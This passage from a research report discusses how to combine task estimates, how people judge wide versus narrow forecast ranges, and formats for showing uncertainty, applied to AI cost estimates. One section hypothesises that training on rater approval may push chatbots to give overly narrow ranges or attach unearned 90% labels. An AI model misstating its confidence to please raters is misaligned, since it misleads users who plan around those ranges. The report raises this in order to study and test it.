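If the tasks are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 9.5 days. Assuming the total follows a bell curve, the 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which gives about 100 plus or minus 16 days. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, ρ is 1, the standard deviation is 30 days and the range is plus or minus 49 days. A correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles the independent range, to plus or minus 30 days.

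Adding the ten lower bounds and the ten upper bounds separately gives plus or minus 49 days. This is correct only if all the tasks reach the same bound together, as they might if one slow worker did all of them. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, call this kind of mistake the summation fallacy. They found it among professionals experienced in estimation and showed that it can make ranges far too wide.

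Expected values, or means, are the only estimates that people can safely add, for example when totaling ten independent tasks that each have the skewed distribution from the start of this section.

| Quantity added | Sum, in days |
|---|---|
| Most likely durations | 70 |
| Medians | 100 |
| Means | 120 |
| 5th percentiles | 37 |
| 95th percentiles | 268 |

The actual 90% range for the total is about 85 to 165 days. A plan based on the medians would overrun nearly four times in five, although each task has an even chance of finishing on time. Skew alone can therefore make overruns about as common as they are in real software projects, though those projects also overrun for other reasons.

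Bernhardsson (2019) argues in *Why software projects take longer than you think* that a few very skewed tasks dominate the expected total, and advises planners to look for those first. Suppose ten tasks each have a median of 10 days, but nine have a σ of 0.3 and one has a σ of 1.5. That one task has a mean of about 31 days, a quarter of the expected total, and accounts for about 99% of the variance. Asking a model for more detail about the other nine would hardly narrow the range.

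Errors on separate activities can cancel out in a project's total. In the three industrial projects that Jørgensen and colleagues studied, the ranges for individual activities contained the actual effort only 21% to 44% of the time, yet the total estimates were off by 6% to 15%. Some of the activity errors may have come from the records, since the researchers had to split and combine logged hours to match the plans.

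A bias shared by every task doesn't cancel out when the estimates are added. By the ratios above, GPT-5's estimates for the six multi-step tasks add up to about an hour, while the work took less than six minutes. Similarly, a model that underestimates renovations will probably underestimate the plumbing, the wiring and the tiling. Asking about each task in a separate query doesn't solve this, because the same model produces all the estimates.

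Estimators can also leave work out when they divide a job into tasks. In Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment with 20 professionals, the software developers made the most detailed breakdowns, but their median estimate was only 660 hours. The engagement managers, who deal with customers and contracts, had a median of 1,550 hours, much closer to the actual 2,400. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that detailed breakdowns omit activities that a comparison with whole projects would include automatically.

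When a model estimates a project task by task, it makes sense to also ask for the total separately, with the outcomes of similar whole projects in the prompt. The task list should include an item for work the other items don't cover. The model can also name causes that would affect several tasks at once, such as a rise in timber prices or a slow permit office.

A short simulation can then combine the parts. Each run draws one value for each shared cause and applies it to all the tasks it affects. It then draws the remaining variation separately for each task and adds up the durations or costs. After several thousand runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the totals are the ends of the range. If the upper end is well below the upper end of the direct estimate, the list is probably missing some work or a shared cause.

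Nobody appears to have compared these approaches on ranges from language models. With any of them, a conformal correction should use past totals, because correct 90% ranges for ten tasks don't determine a 90% range for their total.

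## How people read wide and narrow ranges

A wider range is more likely to contain the true value, but it can also make its author seem to know less. A contractor who prices a kitchen at $50,000 to $250,000 will almost certainly be right, but the client may hire someone who offered $95,000 to $105,000. Readers could likewise pass over a language model whose ranges have the right coverage only because a conformal correction made them several times as wide. In the main experiments on this, people judged human forecasters, most of them fictional, so the results apply to models only by analogy.

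### Trading error against width

*Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) asked participants to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides and later learns the truth. For federal spending on education, one aide answered $20 to $40 billion and the other $18 to $20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion. Participants said which aide they would rather consult again. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three later studies in which people ranked estimates by preference.

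*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) recounts that 90% of participants preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300" for the number of United Nations members in 1987. They had been told the correct number was 159, which only the wider range contains.

That preference is understandable, because the narrow range's midpoint is slightly closer to the truth (off by 14, against 16 for the wide range). The narrow range also has the better interval score at the 90% level, 190 against 250 (lower is better). *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) describes a similar example about the air distance from Chicago to New York, which is 713 miles. Again, 90% preferred a range that missed the true distance, 730–780, to a much wider one that contained it, 700–1,500. But the midpoint of the wide range is off by 387 miles. In these examples, people may therefore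 prefer the narrow range partly because its midpoint is a better estimate.

In Yaniv and Foster's model, a reader judges an error relative to the precision of the estimate:

normalized error = |true value − midpoint| / width

The UN ranges have normalized errors of 1.4 and 0.06. The model then adds a penalty that grows with width, since a wide range is less informative. Suppose this penalty is A × ln(width), where A is the importance of informativeness to the reader:

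dissatisfaction = normalized error + A × ln(width)

A reader with A above about 0.42 will prefer 140–150. Under the same formula, a forecaster's best width is the expected size of the error divided by A. If errors follow a bell curve, that width covers about two-thirds of the answers when A is 0.42 and 31% when A is 1. A forecaster who wants to please such readers would give ranges far narrower than 90% ranges.

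People's ranges are much like this. In 1997, Yaniv and Foster gave the same 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. The first group chose how precisely to answer, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The second gave 95% ranges, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The ranges contained the truth 55% of the time in the first group, 43% in the second and 45% in the third, and their widths did not differ significantly between groups.

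The widths were still informative, because each person's wider ranges tended to have larger errors. The correlations, calculated on logarithms, averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an intuitive range as a sign of the likely size of the error, rather than as bounds that almost certainly contain the truth. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory adjust how coarse their answers are to balance accuracy against informativeness.

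The median person's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to contain 95% of the answers, and even the best person's 5 times as wide. Widening a guess of 200 to 260 million for the US population by a factor of 17, for example, would give a range from below zero to 740 million. The bell-curve conversion used earlier for language models gives a factor of only about 3.5 for ranges that contain 43% of the answers. The difference comes from a few enormous errors, so the factors estimated for models may also be too low.

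### "More certain to be correct" and "conveys more certainty"

"Certain" can describe either the chance that a range is right or the forecaster's knowledge of the outcome. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of question matters by showing participants forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. For example, one team predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4 °C by 2099 and the other 2.2 to 5.4 °C. The researchers asked in some questions which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, and in others which one conveyed more certainty or uncertainty.

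The first five experiments had 923 participants. When asked what a forecast conveyed, most people associated the wide range with uncertainty. When asked about correctness, only about 40% chose the wide range and 25% chose the narrow one, while most of the rest called the two equal. The narrow range can't be more likely to be right, since it lies inside the wide one. Løhre and colleagues report that across both kinds of question, 45% of participants treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one.

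Some of the wrong answers came from the option to call the ranges equal. In an experiment without that option, a majority of participants correctly chose the wide range as more certain to be right. The same participants still rated the narrow team higher for expertise. For temperature, the narrow team averaged 3.79 and the wide team 2.82, a gap larger than the standard deviation of either set of ratings. These ratings don't show whether people follow a forecaster's advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a confidence interval to advice mostly made people more likely to follow it.

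In the sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained both views to 105 students in Oslo and asked them to rate how intuitive, natural, appealing, logical and complicated each one was. The students preferred the view that wide ranges indicate uncertainty, but only by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Neither numerical skill nor scores on a test of careful thinking predicted who preferred it, so better mathematics teaching probably wouldn't remove the preference.

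Readers are often right to take a narrow range as a sign of knowledge. If two calibrated forecasters both give 90% ranges, the one with the narrower ranges knows more. None of the climate forecasts came with a probability, so readers had little except the width to judge by.

Stating probabilities can reverse which range seems more certain. In one of Teigen and colleagues' experiments, two geologists predicted how far lava would flow, without giving probabilities, and 88% of participants said the one with the narrow range conveyed more certainty. In the next experiment, two geologists made predictions about a flood. One gave 4–7 km with 50% probability and the other gave 2–9 km with 90% probability. This time 87% said the one with the wide range conveyed more certainty, and 58% thought this geologist had the more advanced models.

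### Just inside and just outside the bounds

Readers judge ranges differently once they know the outcome. In the flood experiment, the water then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the version, which was always within or on the bounds of the 90% range and outside the 50% range. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), readers rated the 90% forecast 6.06 on average and the 50% forecast 3.17.

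The two geologists may have held the same belief, since a bell curve centred on 5.5 km with a standard deviation of about 2.2 km gives both ranges. The 50% range should miss half the time, so a miss is no evidence against it, but participants still marked it down. A perfectly calibrated model that displayed 50% ranges would therefore look wrong on about half of all questions.

Teigen and colleagues use the term "boundary effect" for the sharp change in judgment at the edge of a range. In another experiment, they compared a single number with a range. One hydrologist predicted that a lake would "most likely" rise by 40 cm, and another that it would "most likely" rise by 20 to 60 cm. The participants, 180 psychology students, learned the actual rise and rated both forecasters from 1 to 7.

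| Actual rise | Correctness of "40 cm" | Correctness of "20–60 cm" | Expertise and trust, "40 cm" | Expertise and trust, "20–60 cm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 6.49 | 5.66 | 6.18 | 5.18 |
| 50 cm | 4.32 | 5.46 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| 60 cm | 3.57 | 5.17 | 4.47 | 5.10 |
| 70 cm | 2.93 | 4.20 | 3.65 | 4.25 |

People rated the range almost equally correct whether the water level was at its centre or its upper bound, but about a point lower when the water was 10 cm above the upper bound. The drop was larger in the lava experiment. For a range with an upper bound of 55 km, the rating was 5.31 when the lava reached 45 km, 5.47 at 55 km and 4.11 at 65 km.

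These ratings resembled the interval score in being nearly flat inside the bounds and getting worse with distance outside them, but they also dropped suddenly at the edge and seem to have included little or no penalty for width. In a third experiment, the narrower forecast also had the better central estimate. One forecast was 5–7 km, with 6 km most likely, the other was 2–8 km, with 5 km most likely, and the flood reached 8 km. Participants still rated the wide forecast as more correct, and stating probabilities of 70% and 90% made no significant difference.

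This seems to contradict the UN example, in which most people preferred the narrow miss. Teigen and colleagues point out that Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate people preferred, not how correct each one was. The wide ranges in Yaniv and Foster's examples were also extremely wide, while the narrow ones only just missed. A reader can think "50–300" was correct and still find "140–150" more useful.

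When the lake rose by exactly 40 cm, the hydrologist who had given a single number scored a full point higher for expertise and trust than the one who had given a range. At 50 cm the two scored almost the same, and at 60 and 70 cm the one who had given the range scored about 0.6 points higher. Since costs and timelines rarely match a single estimate exactly, a range should usually protect the forecaster's reputation once the outcome is known, even if it looked less impressive beforehand.

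### Credibility after an unlikely event

Forecasters can also lose credibility when an event they called unlikely happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark studied this in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, using fictional eruptions, floods and forest fires. In their second experiment, 243 people read a geologist's forecast that a flood or fire was "unlikely" to spread a certain distance, or that the likelihood was "20%" or "10–30%". They rated the geologist's expertise and trustworthiness before and after learning that the event had happened.

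Credibility fell in every group, most of all after "unlikely". Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so the event seems to contradict the forecast more when it does happen. The point and the range did not differ significantly. A third experiment, with 246 people, also found no significant difference between a point of 20%, a narrow range of 15–25% and a wide range of 10–30%.

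The experiments used probability ranges, which work differently from cost ranges. A flood doesn't prove a forecast of 10–30% wrong, because a single event can't show whether its probability was within those bounds. But if a renovation costs more than the upper bound, the cost is clearly outside the range. The experiments are therefore good evidence against using "unlikely" alone, but weak evidence on whether wide cost ranges keep more credibility than narrow ones. With about 80 people in each group, they could also have been too small to detect small differences. Jenkins and colleagues cite earlier work on terrorism forecasts in which forecasters who gave a range were blamed less than those who gave a single percentage.

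### Chance events and knowable facts

A wide range may make an adviser seem ignorant or honest, depending on the kind of uncertainty. In *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield asked 299 people to compare advisers who gave either a single number or a range in answer to questions about an investment, a contractor's bid and a climate projection. The more a participant thought the outcome depended on chance, rather than on facts an expert could know, the more favourably they judged the range. The correlations were 0.43 for the investment, 0.36 for the bid and 0.35 for the climate projection.

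Correlations can't show that beliefs about chance cause the preference, so Rude and colleagues also tried to change those beliefs. They showed 700 people a stock's history as either absolute or relative price changes. Relative changes should make the stock look more random. Participants then chose among five candidates for a trading job, whose forecasts varied in width. The narrowest was exactly $575 and the widest was $495 to $655. Seeing relative changes moved the average choice towards wider ranges, but only by about a third of the step from one candidate to the next. In two more experiments, articles that described court settlements or weight loss as matters of chance had similarly modest effects.

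The clearest contrast came from basketball. Some of the 199 participants judged people who had watched a game and reported the total points scored, while others judged people predicting the total for that evening's game. In both cases, the answers varied in width from exactly 203 points to 140–260 points. Participants rated narrower answers more highly for the finished game but preferred ranges of intermediate width for the coming one.

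The finished game is an extreme case of a knowable fact, because someone who watched it and can only place the total between 140 and 260 paid little attention. Most cost estimates fall between the two games in how knowable they are. A contractor can look up the price of tiles but can't know what is behind a wall. Readers might accept a wide range more readily if they knew that the uncertainty came from what is behind the wall, but a short hint may not be enough. Løhre and colleagues added that temperatures would rise by different amounts "in different countries", and found no detectable difference in how people read the ranges.

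### Whether narrow ranges are rational

Giving narrow ranges may be reasonable if readers value informativeness. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue that people who are unsure of an answer choose the guess that best balances accuracy and informativeness. Accuracy is the probability that the guess is true, and informativeness depends on how many possible answers it rules out. Linnemann and Azhar (2024) give a different formal account based on the same two qualities.

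Suppose a kitchen has a 45% chance of being finished in May, 35% in June and 20% in July. The guess "May" rules out two of the three answers, while "May or June" rules out one but has an 80% chance of being true. In Dorst and Mandelkern's model, the expected value of a guess is

probability that it is true × J^(share of answers ruled out)

where J is larger the more informativeness matters. "May" is the better guess if J is above about 5.6, and "May or June" is better than "May" below that. "June" is never the best guess, because it rules out as many answers as "May" but is less likely to be true.

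This theory can be applied to numbers to defend narrow ranges. A host would rather hear that a guest will arrive "around six" than "between five and nine", although the second answer is much more likely to be right. According to this argument, people get so used to answering this way that when a researcher asks for a 90% range, they still give a sensible guess and pay little attention to the unfamiliar percentage.

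Several findings fit this account. Software developers' 98% ranges were hardly wider than other developers' 80% ranges, and Yaniv and Foster's 95% ranges were no wider than conversational ones. In one experiment, people who had given ten 90% ranges guessed that only about six contained the truth, so they knew their ranges fell short of 90%. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that people's 80% ranges contained 39% of the answers when people gave a range directly, but 57% when they answered a separate question for each bound. A higher lower bound doesn't rule out more answers to the question "What is the lower bound?", so the account predicts that people feel less pressure to be narrow when asked for each bound separately. But separate questions may also make people search their memory twice, which would widen the ranges for a different reason.

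Someone who asks for a 90% range should get one. In conversation, where nobody has specified a level, a range with a 50% chance of being right may well be the most useful. A request for 90% already settles how much informativeness to give up for a better chance of being right. Labelling a narrow range honestly also doesn't make it less informative. A kitchen estimate of $90,000 to $110,000 rules out the same costs whether it is labelled 50% or 90%. But if the correct label is 50%, a household that believes the 90% label will expect a 5% chance of exceeding the upper bound when the real chance is about 25%.

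Defenders can answer that the experiments rarely gave people a reason to be calibrated. Paying for coverage alone would reward absurdly wide ranges, but paying by the interval score would reward honest ones. If people paid by that score still gave ranges that contained only half of the correct answers, informativeness could no longer justify those ranges. The habit of giving narrow ranges might still be good overall if changing it for one unusual task takes more effort than the payment is worth.

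This last defence is much weaker for a language model, because its developers can train it to treat "90%" as part of the question, and a user who wants a more informative range can ask for a 50% one.

### Models trained on human approval

Developers train many chatbots partly on human approval. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers with high predicted approval. None of the experiments above tested how this training affects the numeric ranges chatbots give, so any claim about its effect is an inference from how people read human forecasts.

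Training on raters' judgments will probably make ranges narrower. A rater can see at once that $95,000 to $105,000 is more precise than $70,000 to $150,000, but can't check either range against the final cost of the renovation for months. Yaniv and Foster noted that people, too, get credit for being informative immediately but for being accurate only later. In the lava experiment, before the outcome was known, 87% of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range had the more advanced models. If raters respond to chatbots in the same way, training will reward narrow ranges whether or not they contain the true value.

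Asking the model to state a probability may not prevent this. The wide flood forecast seemed more certain because it was labeled 90% and the other was labeled 50%. A chatbot could learn to put a 90% label on a narrow range, which would combine the appeal of a narrow range with that of a high probability. None of these experiments compared two ranges with the same stated probability, so it is unknown how strongly raters would prefer the narrower one.

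The pressure towards narrow ranges should be weaker when raters can look up the answer, because they will probably mark down a range that misses it, as participants did in the boundary experiments. It should also be weaker for events that depend on chance, where Rude and colleagues' results suggest that raters would prefer a moderate range to a single number. The risk of rewarding ranges that are too narrow is greatest for facts that a rater considers knowable but doesn't check.

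This is consistent with the earlier finding that models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy less well after training on human feedback, but that finding concerned single probabilities, not ranges. A direct test would ask the same model, before and after such training, for 90% ranges on questions with known answers. If the ranges became narrower while the central estimates were no more accurate, the training would be the likely cause of the narrowing.

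## Formats for showing a range

People can like a format for showing a range without understanding it well, and they can make good decisions even with a format they misunderstand. In *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe*, Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin (2015) surveyed 50 representatives of European organizations and found that users of climate forecasts tend to prefer formats they already know. They warn that these are not necessarily the formats people understand best. Most of the experiments below used official statistics, weather or bus times rather than ranges from language models.

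### Digits or words

The first choice is whether to give a numeric range or just say that the figure is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) compared the two in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only that figure, another also saw "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

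The table shows the pooled effects from the online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty.

| Effect on | Numeric range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The BBC readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and one version included a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the rate seem slightly more uncertain and had no significant effect on trust. The word "estimated" had no detectable effect there or online, so a household will probably read "estimated cost: $100,000" as simply $100,000.

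*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26 points. Only the verbal statement significantly lowered trust in the source.

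A second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, is more relevant to cost estimates because it included a forecast. Showing a range of 371 to 1,081 around a forecast of 591 deaths a day did not reduce trust, but it also didn't make the forecast seem more uncertain, even though the upper bound was 83% above the central figure. Ranges may preserve trust partly because some readers barely notice them.

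The comparison also puts verbal descriptions at a slight disadvantage, because "somewhat higher or lower" doesn't indicate how much. Lower trust is not always a bad result, since readers who learn that a number is uncertain have good reason to trust it less. Still, the experiments show that publishing a numeric range reduces readers' trust only slightly.

Labels and colours have similar problems to vague words. *Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that people judged specific outcomes better with numeric ranges than with labels such as "high" or "low" uncertainty. The labels drew attention to uncertainty that people might have overlooked, but some participants gave the labels too much weight and made choices that conflicted with their own values.

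In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people answer customer emails with an AI that ranked eight possible replies. Half saw the AI's confidence in each reply as a decimal and half as a traffic light. The AI's first choice was wrong for two emails. For one, 51 of 53 people with decimals found the right reply, compared with 43 of 51 with traffic lights. For the other, 35 of 53 people with decimals found it, compared with 45 of 51 with traffic lights. The top two replies to that second email scored 0.57 and 0.43 but both had a yellow light, and hiding the difference helped only because the AI had ranked them in the wrong order.

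Adding a note such as "the model is not very sure" to a calibrated range could lead readers to count the same uncertainty twice, because the range is already wider where the model lacks knowledge. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, people who saw a temperature forecast as a set of dots made more cautious decisions when the forecasters also expressed low confidence, although the spread of the dots had a larger effect.

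### Bounds alone or with a best estimate

Two bounds don't show which values between them are more likely. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) studied which values people assume are more likely. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants chose among three distributions: all values equally likely, central values more likely, or extreme values more likely. Roughly equal numbers chose the first two, and a few chose the third. People with better numerical skills were more likely to choose the second.

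The distribution a reader imagines within a range can affect a budget. In the earlier example of a renovation with a median cost of $100,000 and a 90% range of $61,000 to $164,000, a reserve of $129,000 had a 20% chance of being too small. A reader who assumes the 90% probability is spread evenly between the bounds would put that chance at about 36%.

Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made people less likely to choose the flat shape or the one with likely extremes. Simple graphs also reduced the disagreement between readers. These changes also matter because people may see what they want in an ambiguous range. *Seeing what you want to see* reports that motivations and worldviews affected the shape people imagined, but less so when the correct interpretation was clear. An owner who badly wants a new kitchen might similarly focus on the lower bound.

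A best estimate may also help preserve trust. In van der Bles and colleagues' third experiment, reporting that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000" lowered trust in the number by about half a point. Reporting a fall of 116,000 with the same range in brackets did not lower trust significantly, but "116,000 (±99,000)" did, although the bounds are the same. The ± format had no significant effect on trust in the next experiment, on migration, so the evidence against it is weak. A better reason to avoid it for costs is that it can't show a lopsided range.

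A best estimate doesn't prevent every misreading. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early study by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which participants read that the most likely cancer risk from drinking water was 1 in a million, with a possible range of zero to 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest number was the correct one. Readers may be less suspicious of an estimate for a kitchen than of one for a cancer risk, but explaining the best estimate still helps. For a median, "it is as likely to cost more than this as less" is enough.

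### The stated level, and one range or two

In van der Bles and colleagues' first experiment, the text gave a 95% confidence interval for unemployment but called its bounds the "minimum" and "maximum", which implies that the true value can't fall outside them. In their second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to participants. The researchers suggest that, without context, participants couldn't tell whether a range was wide.

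Stating a probability with a range gives readers a basis for judging its width. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* reports three experiments in which people used temperature forecasts to make estimates and decide on precautions. Those who saw ranges with a stated probability were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts than those who saw single numbers. The single-number forecasts had neither a range nor a probability, so the advantage may come from the range rather than the probability.

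Ranges at the usual 90% and 95% levels may not be the easiest to interpret. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 students the average annual rainfall of invented towns, with a range at the 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% level. All the ranges came from nearly the same bell curve. The students quickly estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 or 9 inches of the average.

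The correct answer for 6 inches was 68%. Averaging the published errors gives a typical estimate of about 67% from the 60% ranges but only 58% from the 95% ranges. The students seem to have reduced the probability too much as they moved inwards from the distant bounds. A flat distribution best fit the answers of 94 students with 95% ranges and 32 with 60% ranges.

This supports using lower levels when readers need to understand the whole distribution. But a 60% range misses two times in five, and readers tend to mark forecasters down for misses, even when that many are expected. The true value also has a one-in-five chance of exceeding the upper bound, which is too risky for a household that can't borrow more.

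Showing two ranges, one inside the other, is a possible compromise. For the renovation, the 50% range is about $82,000 to $122,000, and the 90% range is $61,000 to $164,000. The inner range shows where costs are concentrated, and readers can still use the outer one for planning. No experiment seems to have compared one range with two, so the extra numbers could confuse more people than they help.

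People can misunderstand the probabilities and still benefit from the range. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) found that participants' probabilities for the different possibilities added up to more than 100% when they estimated each one separately. This overestimation was not consistently related to the quality of their decisions.

### Text or chart

Some people don't realize that a charted range shows uncertainty, a misunderstanding that text seems to avoid. Joslyn and Savelli call this the deterministic construal error in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*. For example, when a chart shows a range for the daytime high temperature, a reader may think the lower end is the night-time low. Grounds and colleagues found that these errors disappeared when they left out the chart. A household could similarly think that a bar from $61,000 to $164,000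 shows the prices of a basic and a luxury kitchen.

A good chart can lead to better decisions than most text. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), 408 people each made 40 decisions about when to go to a bus stop, and learned the outcome after each one. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for every minute watching television at home and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute waiting at the stop. If they missed the bus, they had to wait for the next one. The coins counted towards real pay.

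The researchers compared the average payoff of each decision with the best possible one. These are the results by the last decision.

| Display | What it showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single time | The most probable arrival time | About 92% of the best payoff |
| Text, 85% | A time with an 85% chance that the bus would come then or later | Similar to the single time |
| Text, 60% or 99% | The same at another level | Close to 20 dots |
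| Interval plot | Nested 50% and 95% ranges | Worse than the dots or the cumulative curve |
| Density curve, with or without a 50% range | A curve that is higher over likelier times | Worse than the dots or the cumulative curve |
| Cumulative curve | The chance of still catching the bus at each time | Nearly as good as 50 dots |
| 20 dots | Equally likely arrival times | About 95% |
| 50 dots | Equally likely arrival times | 97% |

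The dot display, called a quantile dotplot, shows probabilities as counts. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so someone who accepts a 10% risk of missing the bus can count two dots from the left and arrive just after the time of the second dot. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) notes that the width of an interval bar doesn't represent probability in this way.

Decisions with 50 dots were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 7 for the single time. Consistency matters because a designer must consider the people who make the worst decisions as well as the average.

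With text displays, a single 85% bound was almost useless, while 60% and 99% bounds worked fairly well. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people treat both 85% and 99% as a "high chance", rather than concluding that 85% is a bad level in general. They also suggest that one bound can't suit decisions with different costs and benefits. A household has this problem if it sees only an 80% upper bound but needs to be 95% sure.

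In an earlier bus study that Fernandes and colleagues describe, people estimated probabilities more precisely from dots than from density curves, although they found the curves more attractive and some asked for them. The dots lost this advantage when the researchers put too many of them on a small screen.

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) qualifies the main result. Each arrival distribution had a different mean, so a perfectly rational person who knew the full set of distributions could have identified the right one from its mean alone. The dots therefore helped people use information but would have given an ideal reader nothing new. But two renovations with the same median cost can have very different ranges, so leaving out the range would lose information even for an ideal reader.

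Whether dots would beat text for costs is less clear. Participants made 40 similar decisions with immediate feedback, and those shown dots improved as they went, but a household may see only one renovation estimate in ten years.

For costs that build up over time, such as monthly project spending, a chart can also show several possible paths. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* reports that readers overestimated probabilities from charts that summarized a set of forecasts, and that showing the individual forecasts produced the smallest bias. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* drew a few random paths over its ranges. It reports that this helped officials avoid mistaking the edge of a range for a predicted path, although there was no capacity to test this formally.

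### Percentages or counts

A designer can express the confidence level as a percentage or as a track record. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, Zukerman and Maruf (2024) compared the two for an AI that predicted whether people were at risk of heart disease. The percentage version described the AI as "90% confident". The other version added that the AI had been right for 180 of 200 similar people. Of the 86 participants, 29 saw both versions and the rest saw one.

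People who saw both versions were asked which would help them make a better decision about accepting the prediction. They chose the counts in 90 of 116 replies and the percentage alone in 10. This preference is hard to interpret, because the counts always came second and included the percentage as well. The counts did not make these people significantly more likely to accept the AI's predictions, and among people who saw only one version, ratings did not differ significantly between versions.

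The percentage itself had a much larger effect on acceptance. On a seven-point scale, a confidence of 90% raised willingness to accept a prediction by about half a point, while 65% lowered it by a quarter to half a point. People who saw only the count version also became more willing when the record covered 200 people and less willing when it covered 20, which is sensible because a success rate measured on 20 cases is much noisier. But the study used only four of the eight combinations of prediction, confidence and record size, so the effect of size can't be fully separated from those of the other two.

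For a range, the equivalent would be "180 of the last 200 ranges like this one contained the final cost". This format reports measured coverage instead of the coverage the model claims, an advantage the experiment didn't test. The 200 cases have to come from outside the calibration set, since a conformal correction already fits the ranges to that set.

### Rounding and units

Exact bounds such as $61,052 to $163,797 suggest more precision than any renovation estimate could have. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* explains that round numbers signal an approximation, and that forecasters predict 10 to 30 mm of rain rather than 9 to 31 mm. Round bounds are also easier to process.

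Rounding outwards is safer. For the same renovation, $60,000 to $165,000 has a 91% chance of containing the cost, compared with 87% for $65,000 to $160,000. Small quantities need finer steps, because rounding a range of 2.6 to 3.4 days to the nearest whole day would leave only "3 days".

The unit can also suggest precision. In 2012, Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz reported that people treated estimates in finer units as more exact, so "365 days" seemed more precise than "one year". A rough schedule is therefore better given in weeks or months than in days. Both bounds should use the same unit, since "$950 thousand to $1.2 million" makes the reader convert one of them before comparing.

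### One estimate in three formats

Each of the following formats could show the renovation cost from the earlier example. The misreadings are inferences from the experiments above, which did not test these displays of a cost.

The text version might read, "The renovation is equally likely to cost more or less than $100,000. There is a 90% chance it will cost between $60,000 and $165,000, and about a 5% chance it will cost more." A reader may remember only the $100,000 and budget for that, which leaves an even chance of running short. Without the last clause, some readers would take $165,000 as the maximum.

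The second version is a bar showing two nested ranges in thousands of dollars. The double line covers the middle 50%, the full line covers 90%, and the circle marks the median.

```
40        60        80        100       120       140       160       180
          |----------=========o===========--------------------|
```

The bar makes it easy to see that the cost could exceed the estimate by more than it could fall below it. But a reader may take the ends as the prices of a basic and a luxury kitchen, or assume that every cost in between is equally likely. A caption such as "possible final costs of the kitchen you described" would prevent the first misreading but not the second.

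The third version shows 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance.

| Under $60,000 | $60,000–80,000 | $80,000–100,000 | $100,000–120,000 | $120,000–140,000 | $140,000–160,000 | Over $160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ● | ●●●● | ●●●●● | ●●●●● | ●● | ●● | ● |

A household can see at once that a budget of $140,000 would be too small in 3 cases out of 20. But people may think the dots show what 20 real kitchens have cost, when they show a model's estimate.

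## How people act on a range from an adviser or an AI

A homeowner may find a model's cost estimate believable and still budget by their own first guess. Experiments on advice therefore compare what people decide before and after they see it. The usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

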